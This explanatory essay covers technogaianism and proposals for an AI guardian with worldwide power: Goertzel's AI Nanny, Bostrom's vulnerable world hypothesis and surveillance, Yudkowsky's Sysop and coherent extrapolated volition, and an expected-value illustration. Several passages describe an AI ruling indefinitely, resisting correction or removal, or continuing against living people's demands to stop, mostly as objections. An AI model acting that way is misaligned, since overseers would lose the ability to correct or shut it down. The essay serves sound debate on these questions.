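# Technogaianism and the Question of Trusting a Benevolent AI Guardian

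## What is technogaianism, and how does it lead to the idea of a guardian?

Technogaianism is the environmental view that people should develop and use advanced technology to restore and protect the Earth. The word combines "techno-" with "gaian", after the Gaia hypothesis of the British scientist James Lovelock. Technogaians argue that technology tends to become cleaner and more efficient with time, and that some of it could undo environmental damage. They suggest, for example, that engineered microbes might digest hazardous waste, and that molecular nanotechnology, a still hypothetical way of building things molecule by molecule, might turn landfill into useful material. Many radical environmentalists hold instead that technology degrades nature, and that the Earth will recover only if people rely on it less.

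The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with close ties to transhumanism, classes technogaianism as a movement within transhumanism, according to the definition Heflin quotes in *Why Technogaianism?* (2016). The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling set out an early version of the outlook in his Viridian Manifesto of 2000. The sociologist James Hughes recounts in *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective* (2021) that Sterling thought greens had an image problem because the future they offered was dour and pastoral, and that he wanted them to present an exciting high-tech one instead.

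In *7 Best-Case Scenarios for the Future of Humanity*, George Dvorsky (2013), a Canadian futurist who chaired the IEET's board, briefly described what technogaians hope for. He wrote that technology could clean up the Earth, supply sustainable energy and even transform the planet, leaving it lusher and more diverse than at any time in its history. He added defences against asteroid impacts, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. He also mentioned weather control, humans re-engineered to live in harmony with their environment, and ecosystems redesigned so that animals no longer eat one another. He listed these as possibilities, without a plan for achieving them, and they differ greatly in ambition, since cleaning a river is a local job but ending predation would require detailed control of most of the living world.

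Two other views overlap with technogaianism. Bright green environmentalism, a term the writer Alex Steffen coined in 2003, is the broader of the two and relies on social innovation and better design as much as on new machines. Technogaians put more weight on technologies that are still emerging or do not yet exist. Ecomodernists, who published a manifesto in 2015, want to separate human prosperity from environmental damage by concentrating farming, energy production and settlement on less land, so that people interfere less with nature. Like technogaians, they favour nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but the future Dvorsky describes would involve much more interference with nature.

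### The Gaia hypothesis

Lovelock's hypothesis is that living things and their surroundings form a single self-regulating system that keeps the Earth fit for life. He developed it with the microbiologist Lynn Margulis through the 1970s, and many scientists did not believe it. The obvious difficulty is explaining how bacteria, plants and animals could regulate the climate when none of them intends to.

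In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson answered with Daisyworld, a computer model that Noema's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* explains. It simulates a planet with only two species, black daisies and white daisies, and a star that slowly grows hotter and cooler. Black daisies absorb light and warm the planet, and white daisies reflect light and cool it. When the temperature rises, white daisies have the advantage, so they spread and the planet cools. When the temperature falls too low, black daisies spread and the planet warms. The daisies keep the temperature within bounds without aiming to. Daisyworld won over some sceptics. It shows that regulation without a regulator is possible, but not that the real Earth works this way.

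Lovelock warned against reading too much into the name Gaia. In a 1979 passage quoted in *Gaia Theory and the Anthropocene*, he compared talk of Gaia as a sentient being to sailors calling a ship "she". Gaia in his scientific sense has no aims, makes no decisions and cannot stop a laboratory from releasing a dangerous organism. A planetary protector that could do these things would have to be something other than Gaia.

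### Transhumanism and techno-progressivism

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the current limits of the human body and mind. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2001) traced its contemporary form to affluent American internet culture and described its usual politics as militant libertarianism, though he also saw the movement becoming more diverse.

Heflin complains that most transhumanists neglect the natural environment, and he offers them a selfish reason to care. He argues that an AI that learns from the behaviour around it will tend to copy that behaviour, so one that learns while humans are exterminating other species might later exterminate humans. He is worried about a superintelligence, an intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Heflin concedes that nobody can know whether this would happen, and he gives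 no evidence that a superintelligence would imitate its makers in this respect. Still, his essay is one of the few that directly connect technogaianism with advanced AI, and it presents the AI as a danger to guard against.

Techno-progressivism is the view that technology can emancipate people when legitimate, accountable democratic authorities regulate it and people share its costs and benefits fairly. The critic Dale Carrico, who helped shape the idea, asked in *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (2005) why English has no familiar word for someone who takes technology seriously and is alert to both its promises and its dangers. Hughes first called his version "democratic transhumanism" and later adopted "technoprogressive" as more elegant. In an interview that the IEET published, he listed what democracy requires on this view, including strong guarantees of civil liberties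 and minority rights and a relatively equal distribution of wealth and power.

Hughes's 2021 essay combines the environmental and political views. He uses "technoprogressive" and "technoGaian" almost as synonyms for a position between ecomodernism and ecosocialism. Its supporters want industrial planning, a stronger welfare state and public ownership of resource industries. He writes that any democratic planning of the human economy is also a democratic planning of the Earth system, but the planners answer to voters. He also reports approvingly that the French group AFT-Technoprog's 2020 Viridian Declaration would permit geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) only where people could reverse it without new technology.

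A technogaian need not accept all of this, and can favour clean technology without having an opinion about planning. But accountability is essential to techno-progressivism, so a techno-progressive has reason to ask anyone who proposes putting a powerful AI in charge how it would be held accountable.

### From caring for the planet to putting an AI in charge

Here, a guardian is an agent or institution with the power to prevent dangerous uses of technology worldwide and the duty to act for everyone's good. It could be a world government, but most of the interest is in an AI guardian. Life under a guardian would be a managed future, in which the guardian, rather than the people living under it, would set or limit the main course of events.

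The usual definitions of technogaianism don't include an AI guardian. To arrive at one, a person has to move from caring for the planet to managing it, then to managing the technology that threatens it, and then to giving that work to an AI. Each step needs its own argument. A technogaian can stop at caring for the planet, for example by building solar farms or breeding crops that need less pesticide.

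The case for managing the planet starts from the power people already have over it. Stewart Brand, who later signed the ecomodernist manifesto, opened his *Whole Earth Catalog* with the line "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." Forty years later, according to Legal Planet's *Earth System Interventions for Sustainability* (2021), he changed "might as well" to "have to", which made the task an obligation. People are altering the climate whether or not they mean to, he reasons, so they had better do it competently. David Turner, who writes a blog on the Earth system at Oregon State University, agrees that people have this obligation, though he admits the project has an air of hubris. In *Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude*, Turner (2025) divides management into three tasks: monitoring the system, building models to understand it and plan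 for it, and organising a body to deliberate and decide.

A reasonable alternative is to do less. If the Earth regulates itself, people might do best to stop disturbing it. Gaia theory does not settle the matter, because it could also support the conclusion that this regulation is failing under human pressure and needs help. Even Hughes, whose ambitions are large, would have planners control only the "commanding heights" and leave many natural processes to organise themselves.

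Unlike deflecting asteroids, managing dangerous technology means managing people. A system that prevents the misuse of nanotechnology has to watch workshops and laboratories, and sometimes stop people from doing what they want to do. The argument for such a system rests on the size of the possible harm. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) argued that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and AI might each cause a catastrophe through war, terrorism or accident. Libertarians would normally require a firm to insure against the damage it could do, but Hughes asked what insurance policy covers the accidental destruction of the biosphere. He concluded that only governments could provide the necessary protection, and noted that some prominent libertarian transhumanists had come to accept government action for the same reason. His argument supports a democratic regulator, but it does not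 by itself support a single power over the whole world, especially an unelected one.

The last step is to make the guardian an AI, and the argument for this is about competence. Turner observes that the human brain cannot absorb information as fast as the world now produces it, and that machine learning often can. His examples are software that already balances supply and demand on regional electricity grids, where thousands of rooftop solar panels have made the job much harder, and data-driven models that help forecast extreme weather. He then goes much further in a single sentence, suggesting that a superintelligent AI might eventually be better than humans at devising choices about global governance.

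Turner offers that as a possibility, but it leaves two gaps in the argument. An AI that devises better choices could offer them as advice to human decision-makers, so its greater competence isn't in itself a reason to give it power. Skill in reaching goals also isn't evidence that the goals are good. Turner raises the second problem himself in a February 2025 post on the "technobiosphere", his name for a future fusion of the living world with human technology. He asks who will bring this fusion about and answers "us". The technobiosphere would regulate itself through human consciousness and "perhaps eventually" AI, but he warns that superintelligent agents may come to care more about their own survival than about the biosphere's.

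Dvorsky's list includes both a bright green Earth, his second scenario, and an AI guardian, which appears in his third. The third begins with the Singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence drives change faster than people can follow. He thinks it could well exterminate humanity, but if designers shape the machines' goals correctly, the result might be a "friendly AI" that can do no harm and serves as a "supremely powerful overseer and protector". He says that many of his scenarios are compatible, so a green Earth might also have an AI overseer, but he does not argue that the first leads to the second. He comes closest to connecting them when he quotes a Richard Brautigan poem in which "machines of loving grace" watch over people whom a "cybernetic ecology" has returned to nature. The poem does not describe how the machines came to be loving. Later designers have tried to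 fill in more detail. Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", for instance, would police technology for a limited time and then give up control.

### Planetary sapience and the Novacene

Two bodies of writing connect AI and the planet more closely than Dvorsky does, but neither describes a guardian in the full sense.

Nils Gilman of the Berggruen Institute uses the term "planetary sapience" for a possible merging of human, machine and Earth intelligences, after which technology would help keep the planet in balance. In *The Infrastructure Of Planetary Sapience*, Gardels sees early signs of it in two systems. The first is Microsoft's Aurora, a model trained on more than a million hours of geophysical data. Its developers report that it beats operational forecasts of air quality, ocean waves and tropical cyclone tracks while using far less computing power. The second is Google's Earth AI, which combines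 models of satellite imagery, population and environment with a reasoning agent, so users can ask, for example, which Indian cities have the most vulnerable people at high risk of flooding by a given date.

Both systems help people see and predict, but neither decides what to do about a flood or can compel a government to act. Gardels hopes that people will use the knowledge to change politics, so that states replace rivalry with what he calls "Gaiapolitik", the securing of a livable biosphere for all. Globaia, which has its own account of planetary sapience, describes people as the guardians of the Earth, with AI as one part of the intelligence they draw on. On both accounts, planetary sapience is compatible with humans making every decision.

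Lovelock went much further in his book *Novacene* (2019), named after the age he says will follow the present one. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an article adapted from the book, Lovelock (2020) predicts that AI systems will give rise to beings that design and build themselves and soon become thousands, then millions, of times more intelligent than humans. He calls them cyborgs, though he means entirely electronic life. He argues that people need not fear them because "Gaia will keep the peace." The Sun threatens to overheat the Earth, and organic life keeps the planet cool. The cyborgs will need a cool planet too, so he argues that they will preserve organic life for their own sake.

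This view is strikingly calm. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene* contrasts it with the fears of Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk, and The Ecologist's *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry* remarks on how little the gap in intelligence seems to trouble Lovelock. His reasoning only weakly supports this calm. He says that the cyborgs will need organic life "initially at least", which leaves open what happens later. Forests and ocean algae might cool the Earth without any humans. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* reports that the cyborgs will probably also use geoengineering to cool the Earth. If that worked well enough, it would remove their reason for keeping any organic life.

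Even if the argument holds, the cyborgs would protect people out of self-interest. Lovelock says they might see humans as humans see plants, and might exhibit live humans much as Kew Gardens exhibits plants to Londoners. People would be no more in charge of the cyborgs than a pet is in charge of its owner. In the Novacene, then, cyborgs would manage the future without a guardian's duty to act for everyone's good. Lovelock expects humanity to be safe because the cyborgs have a use for a living planet, whereas supporters of a guardian want an AI that protects people for their own sake.

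Supporters of an AI guardian hold that some technologies may become so dangerous that only a guardian with worldwide power could prevent their misuse, and that a well-made AI could use that power for everyone's good. Opponents reply that an AI that powerful could also resist anyone who tried to correct or remove it, so people would have to trust it blindly, with no evidence that could reveal a mistake and no way to withdraw their trust.

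## Why would anyone want a global guardian for technology?

Most supporters of a guardian begin by predicting that technology will keep making destruction easier. A weapon that once took a government and thousands of engineers to build may one day take only a small group, or one angry person with a laboratory. Someone would then have to notice any attempted attack, anywhere in the world, and stop it in time, which no existing government can do.

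Goertzel (2011) based his argument for an AI guardian on this forecast in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. An AI researcher who was then a fellow of the IEET, he calls the AI Nanny "odious" and writes that he came to his conclusion "gradually and reluctantly". He compares it with government, which he also dislikes but thinks people need. He argues that Stone Age people could do without government because they were few and had few dangerous technologies, but that larger and better-armed societies needed it. He expects that people with still more destructive technology will need a stronger overseer.

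### Goertzel's five premises

In order, his premises are:

1. People cannot in practice halt the exponential advance of technology, even if they want to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. As technology advances, humans become less able to monitor its development around the world and to head off radically dangerous events.
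4. An AI Nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than an AI, or any other technology, that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long constraint on developing new technologies is undesirable.

The first four are empirical, and Goertzel thinks they are likely but not certain. The fifth is normative. It states what people ought to want, so no evidence about technology could prove it, and a person content to live with today's machines forever could accept the other four and reject it. Goertzel concludes that trying to build an AI Nanny is "probably a good idea".

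To illustrate the second premise, Goertzel asks readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists, and to compare what they could do now with what they could do in a couple of decades. The fourth premise is his response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who proposed directly building a vastly superhuman AI whose goals would stay friendly while it rewrote itself. Goertzel would welcome such a machine but thinks nobody has any idea how to make one. The Nanny would be only mildly superhuman and would avoid rapid changes to its own intelligence, so its builders could postpone the hardest part of the problem, and people would have 200 years of protection in which to work on it.

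### Giving up dangerous technology

A simpler response to a dangerous technology is to avoid developing it. Writers on the subject call this relinquishment, and Goertzel considers a broad and a narrow version.

The computer scientist Bill Joy and the environmental writer Bill McKibben favour broadly giving up advanced technology. As Goertzel describes their view, technology has gone far enough, and much more of it will make humans obsolete or destroy them. He objects that they say little about how to do this. Power is divided among many states and corporations, and if some of them gave up a technology, others would carry on. If the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he expects that China and Russia would take advantage of the economic and political opportunity.

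The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wants only "fine-grained relinquishment", in which people give up the particular lines of work that are too dangerous and pursue the rest. Everyone would give up less this way, but somebody has to decide which work is too dangerous and enforce the ban. Goertzel thinks government regulators are too slow and unsophisticated to keep up. Enforcement also gets harder with each advance, because the forbidden work takes less money and training, so more people can do it. Kurzweil admits that choosing the right level of detail is the most challenging issue, but he believes people can settle it. Goertzel doubts that they can without some form of AI Nanny to guide and enforce the rules, which would make fine-grained relinquishment one of the guardian's jobs.

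Goertzel's case against broad relinquishment is weaker than it looks. He grants that installing an AI Nanny would require either one party to seize power or the leading governments to cooperate more than they do today, and he expects this cooperation to become much easier once leaders see the danger. But governments that could agree to put a machine in charge of the world could presumably also agree to stop building certain technologies. Goertzel could reply that they would only have to agree to install the AI Nanny once, whereas they would have to enforce a ban every year against anyone who cheated. That seems fair, though nobody could reverse the agreement to install it.

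### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if all five premises are true, an AI Nanny could still be a terrible idea, because they do not imply that it would do what its builders intended. The fourth premise is only that an AI Nanny would be easier to build than a machine that nobody knows how to build, so building one could still be far too hard. Goertzel admits that he has no perfect way to specify its goals. He answers only "Oops" when he imagines a critic asking what happens if someone notices a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody can undo it.

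The third premise faces a different objection. Humans may be falling behind with current methods, but the Nanny would depend on worldwide surveillance, which Goertzel expects to improve fast whether or not anyone builds a Nanny. Human authorities could use the same cameras and software. To answer this objection, he would have to show that the people in the system are the bottleneck, and his main evidence for that is the familiar slowness of regulators.

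The fifth premise counts against the Nanny too. Two hundred years is arguably already a very long constraint, and Goertzel calls the number somewhat arbitrary. If people have not solved the hard problems by then, he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. Doing this often enough would create the permanent constraint he wanted to avoid.

The premises support a more modest conclusion, that people should study an AI Nanny and compare it seriously with the alternatives. Goertzel ends close to this position, describing his article as a "call to brains" and asking for less odious ideas that are still moderately realistic.

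### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Goertzel treats the growing danger as a trend that most readers will recognise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, examined it much more closely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than wise policy.

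Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Explaining the danger to his colleagues would have spread the secret, but without an explanation few of them would have stopped publishing. Even if Szilard had persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics, expelled students would have speculated about the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informers, raided homes and executed people on the spot for possessing the materials.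 Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight one another with nuclear weapons.

The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

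- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
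- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Easy nukes are an example of what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction is so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring down civilization. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful states have an incentive to use a terrible weapon, for example because whoever strikes first escapes retaliation. In Type-2b, many ordinary people each gain by doing a little damage, as they might by emitting carbon dioxide if the climate were several times more sensitive to it. In Type-0, well-coordinated people go ahead with something they believe is worth the risk and, through bad luck, turn out to be wrong. Goertzel's second premise mainly concerns Type-1. A guardian against all four types would have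 to restrain governments and regulate everyday commerce as well as catch terrorists.

Bostrom arrives at policing and governance by ruling out the alternatives. He finds giving up technological development in general "exceedingly unpromising", because inventive activity would have to stop almost everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour avoiding particular technologies, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium, and developing protective technologies before destructive ones. These measures provide more time, but they do not help if defence remains much harder than attack.

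Changing people's motives would do little against Type-1 dangers. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who would wreck civilization if they could, might lower the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would take ten thousand such people to do it, or a hundred, or one. If the possibilities are spread evenly over five powers of ten, halving the number of these people makes a difference in only about 6% of the range, because a factor of two is about 0.3 of one power of ten. Secrecy fails because others rediscover the secret, and deterrence fails against people who do not care about getting caught.

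That leaves surveillance good enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings, and human officers look into anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. Policing within states cannot stop the states themselves from using the worst weapons, so some global authority would have to ban those weapons and inspect for them. It would also have to deal with any state that refused to monitor its own citizens, since a pathogen from a single country could kill billions. He adds that these systems would take time to set up, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning.

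Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims to have found a reason for stronger policing and governance, but expressly does not judge whether they would be desirable overall. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In his Panopticon, AI does the watching but human officers decide what to do, and the global power could be an international institution or a dominant superpower, so he is not asking for an AI guardian. His argument supports one only if a reader adds something like Goertzel's belief that humans are too slow for the job.

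### Replies to Bostrom

Responding to an early version of the hypothesis in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the danger more seriously but is uneasy about the proposed solution.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) contrasts that hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, the idea that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even with today's weak policing and governance. He points out that nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both are about all possible future technologies. People's beliefs here depend a good deal on their training. He suspects that physicists and chemists find a vulnerable world easier to believe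 in than economists do, because they have seen simple rules produce enormous surprises.

Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface of magnesium sand to show that a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it. Fire would be almost unknown there, but magnesium burns in carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the landscape alight by making a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen admits he has done only basic checks of the chemistry. The example makes the hypothesis easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that Earth is vulnerable in a similar way.

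Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, observes that over the past four centuries individuals have gained far more power while violence between people has declined. A common explanation is that norms and institutions improved faster than weapons did. He does not trust this to continue, because he expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive instructions that would let an ordinary person do catastrophic damage. There might be no defence against some of them. If there were an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, he writes, the only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. Although Nielsen does not want a guardian, this is perhaps the best reason anyone has given for having one.

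Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause mayhem but not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, at enormous expense, and he thinks bioengineering now puts world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost. He proposes increasing what he calls the supply of safety, as people have done with fire. They rely on fire-resistant materials, alarms, building codes and fire brigades rather than trying to make matches safe, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on such measures. Firms supply safety well when customers feel the harm at once, as in aviation, and badly when the harm is slow or falls on everyone, as with asbestos or air pollution. Engineered viruses would be a problem of the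 second kind, and Nielsen concedes that nobody yet has a convincing programme for it.

This kind of safety still involves a lot of surveillance. Nielsen notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most of its targets, yet such companies seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. He hopes for "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it could detect catastrophic threats while preserving people's liberties. One existing idea is to encrypt orders for synthetic DNA so that a screening service can check them for dangerous sequences without reading the rest. In the 2026 essay, Nielsen insists that the protections must be built into the design, because a trusted governing authority is a "single point of failure". An AI guardian would be such an authority unless somebody could build the same protections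 into it.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a blind draw. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes that researchers map the tree of possible technologies in advance, so that people know roughly where the black balls are and can leave them in the urn. He remarks that repairing a car also looks exceedingly unpromising to someone who knows nothing about engines. But a mechanic works on a machine that other people designed and have repaired many times, and nobody has that kind of experience with technologies that do not exist yet. A good map might also help the wrong people find the black balls.

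Ćirković's other point is more awkward for supporters of a guardian. He argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people, so the apocalyptic residual is not fixed. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and he leaves the size of the effect unknown. But if the effect is real, harsh surveillance would create some of the people it is meant to catch.

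### An illustration: how likely must the guardian be to be good?

The calculation below is an illustration, and its yearly risks are assumptions, not estimates. It uses Goertzel's term of 200 years.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is the same every year, r. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through 200 years is (1 − r)^200. That is about 13% if r is 1%, 37% if r is 0.5%, and 82% if r is 0.1%.

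Suppose a good guardian would remove the risk entirely, and a bad one would be as bad as the catastrophe. If survival has a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0, the expected value without a guardian is the chance of survival, S. With a guardian that has a chance p of being good, the expected value is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p. A guardian is therefore worth having only if p is greater than S.

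At a yearly risk of 1%, people should accept a guardian with only a 20% chance of being good, even though it would be four times as likely to ruin them as to save them. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, they should turn down even a guardian with an 80% chance of being good. Both risks sound small, but whether building a guardian is prudent or reckless depends on which is closer to the truth, and nobody knows how to measure that.

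The calculation compares the guardian with doing nothing, which is too easy a test, because every other remedy that works raises the standard the guardian must meet. If better laboratory security, vaccines and treaties could cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the guardian would have to beat 37% instead of 13%. If they could cut it to 0.1%, the guardian would have to beat 82%.

The yearly risk is also unlikely to stay constant. As Bostrom points out, a vulnerability can open when someone discovers a weapon and close when someone finds a defence. If the risk were 1% for 20 years and 0.1% for the next 180, the chance of surviving all 200 years would be about 68%, compared with 13% at a steady 1%. Goertzel expects the danger to grow, and a risk of 0.1% for a century followed by 1% for another century would give about 33%. A low initial risk is a reason to wait and learn how to make a better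 guardian. At 0.1% a year, waiting 20 years carries about a 2% chance of catastrophe, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good guardian from 50% to just over 51%. At 1% a year, waiting would have to raise that chance above 61%.

Finally, a bad guardian could be worse than extinction, because a cruel ruler that no one could remove might keep people alive and miserable for a very long time. If such a ruler is as much worse than extinction as survival is better, its value is −1, and p must exceed (1 + S) / 2.

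| Assumed yearly risk | Required chance of a good guardian, if a bad one is as bad as catastrophe | Required chance, if a bad one is that much worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 57% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 91% |

A clumsy guardian might be better than catastrophe, and that would lower these figures. But many of the events Bostrom counts as devastation fall well short of extinction. A civilization that had lost 15% of its people could probably rebuild, whereas people under a bad guardian might never be able to remove it.

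## What kinds of AI guardian have been proposed?

Proposals for an AI guardian differ in what the guardian may and may not do, who sets its aims, and when its rule ends. Most of the detailed ones come from Yudkowsky and Goertzel, who wrote them between 2001 and 2011 and read each other's work. Neither had a machine to test his ideas on, so all of these designs are sketches.

### The Sysop

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagined a superintelligence acting as the operating system of the solar system, and later of all the space that humans occupy. He called it the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. The Sysop would let people use matter as they liked, with a few exceptions, much as an operating system lets programs do most things but refuses a few instructions. In his example, a man can do anything he wants with the mass he controls, but he gets an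 "illegal operation" error if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but he uses it to argue that an all-powerful guardian need not be meddlesome.

The Sysop would stop people from attacking others, or from creating a conscious being to torment it, even on a home computer. Otherwise it would let people do as they chose. Each of the six billion people then alive could transfer their mind to a computer and receive an equal share of the solar system. Those who preferred to remain biological humans could stay on Earth, where Yudkowsky hopes the Sysop's presence would be "utterly unobtrusive".

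Yudkowsky explains why he wants a single system by discussing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises. He finds it hard to believe that the polises are at peace. If attack is stronger than defence, one aggressor can destroy the others. If defence is stronger, the rulers of one polis could torture trillions of victims and nobody outside could break in to help them. He also doubts that a world could safely keep adding superintelligences, each with its own makers and morals. He compares this to turning over cards from a deck, where the ace of spades eventually comes up.

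As an illustration, if each new superintelligence has an assumed 1% chance of being an aggressor, independently of the rest, a hundred of them will include at least one aggressor about 63% of the time. A Sysop that prevents the other ninety-nine reduces the risk to 1%. However, that remaining risk is that the Sysop itself is an aggressor, in which case there is no other superintelligence to oppose it.

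Yudkowsky thinks the AI, not its programmers, should decide whether to have a Sysop. The programmers would give the AI its basic moral principles, and it would use those and the facts to work out whether a Sysop was a good idea. He regards "No one entity can be trusted with power" as a factual claim, which the AI would check like any other. If the claim were true, the AI would favour many independent civilizations. He expects the AI to find it false, since he thinks the tendency to abuse power is a product of human evolution that an AI need not share. This is a way to keep programmers from imposing their politics, but it leaves the AI to judge whether it should rule. The Sysop's rule has no set end and would presumably last as long as the AI thought it useful.

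### Coherent extrapolated volition

The outcome then depends on the principles the AI starts with. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed deriving them from humanity as a whole. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

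In other cases, the AI must account for more than a missing fact. Suppose Fred plans to murder Steve and says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people. An AI that can examine Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, and that he believes hatred never justifies killing. If Fred felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him. The AI would conclude that murdering Steve is not part of Fred's volition, even though he has decided to do it.

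Coherent extrapolated volition applies this method to everyone together. The AI estimates what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further in one another's company. It then acts where their wishes agree. Yudkowsky describes three things that can weaken an extrapolated wish:

- Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI cannot tell which of several things a person would end up wanting.
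- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he or she is now.

The AI would consider how strong and clear people's wishes were, as well as how many people held them, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so people's wiser selves could warn them off a mistake more easily than push them towards something they did not understand. Within two days of writing these rules, Yudkowsky worried that they would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He demoted them to features that humanity might or might not choose, but left both versions in the essay.

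Yudkowsky could accept being unsure because he meant the design only as a starting point, or "initial dynamic", for finding out what people would like in its place. They might want a different AI, a legislative procedure or a constitution. On SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, he added that humanity's collective volition might choose to write something other than a Friendly AI, his term for an AI that reliably benefits people. The AI's rule would therefore end when humanity's extrapolated volition favoured ending it. If that volition favoured having no such system at all, the AI would shut down in an orderly way. As people grew wiser, their actual decisions would come to match their volitions, and the system would in effect become direct voting.

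Yudkowsky calls this a built-in escape hatch, and the Sysop has nothing like it. But only extrapolated people can use it, and they exist only in the AI's calculations. If living people demanded that the AI stop, it might carry on if it calculated that their wiser selves would be horrified by the result of stopping. Yudkowsky would not allow a human to override another human this way. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. He thinks different precautions are appropriate for an AI.

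One precaution Yudkowsky considered was a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no. But a good future might look dreadful to someone from the present. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, and thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge might therefore veto a future that people would come to value, but without a judge, no living person would have checked it. Yudkowsky left the question open and said he might abandon the whole theory the following year.

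### AI Buddha and AI Big Brother

*Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) offered two options, "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother". Goertzel used "Transcension" to mean any fundamental change that technology brings about in the nature of life and mind, whether it takes a week or ten thousand years. He doubted that anything as complicated as human values would survive an AI's repeated rewriting of itself, and thought that simple, abstract principles had a better chance.

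The AI Buddha would bring about a Transcension by making itself vastly superintelligent. It would be guided by "Voluntary Joyous Growth", which means maximising happiness, growth and choice together. Goertzel includes growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe, because maximising happiness alone might reduce the universe to one endless wave of pleasure with no minds left in it. He adds choice because an AI that cared only about happiness and growth might painlessly replace humans with happier and more productive beings. Valuing choice would give the AI a reason to leave people as they are if they wish.

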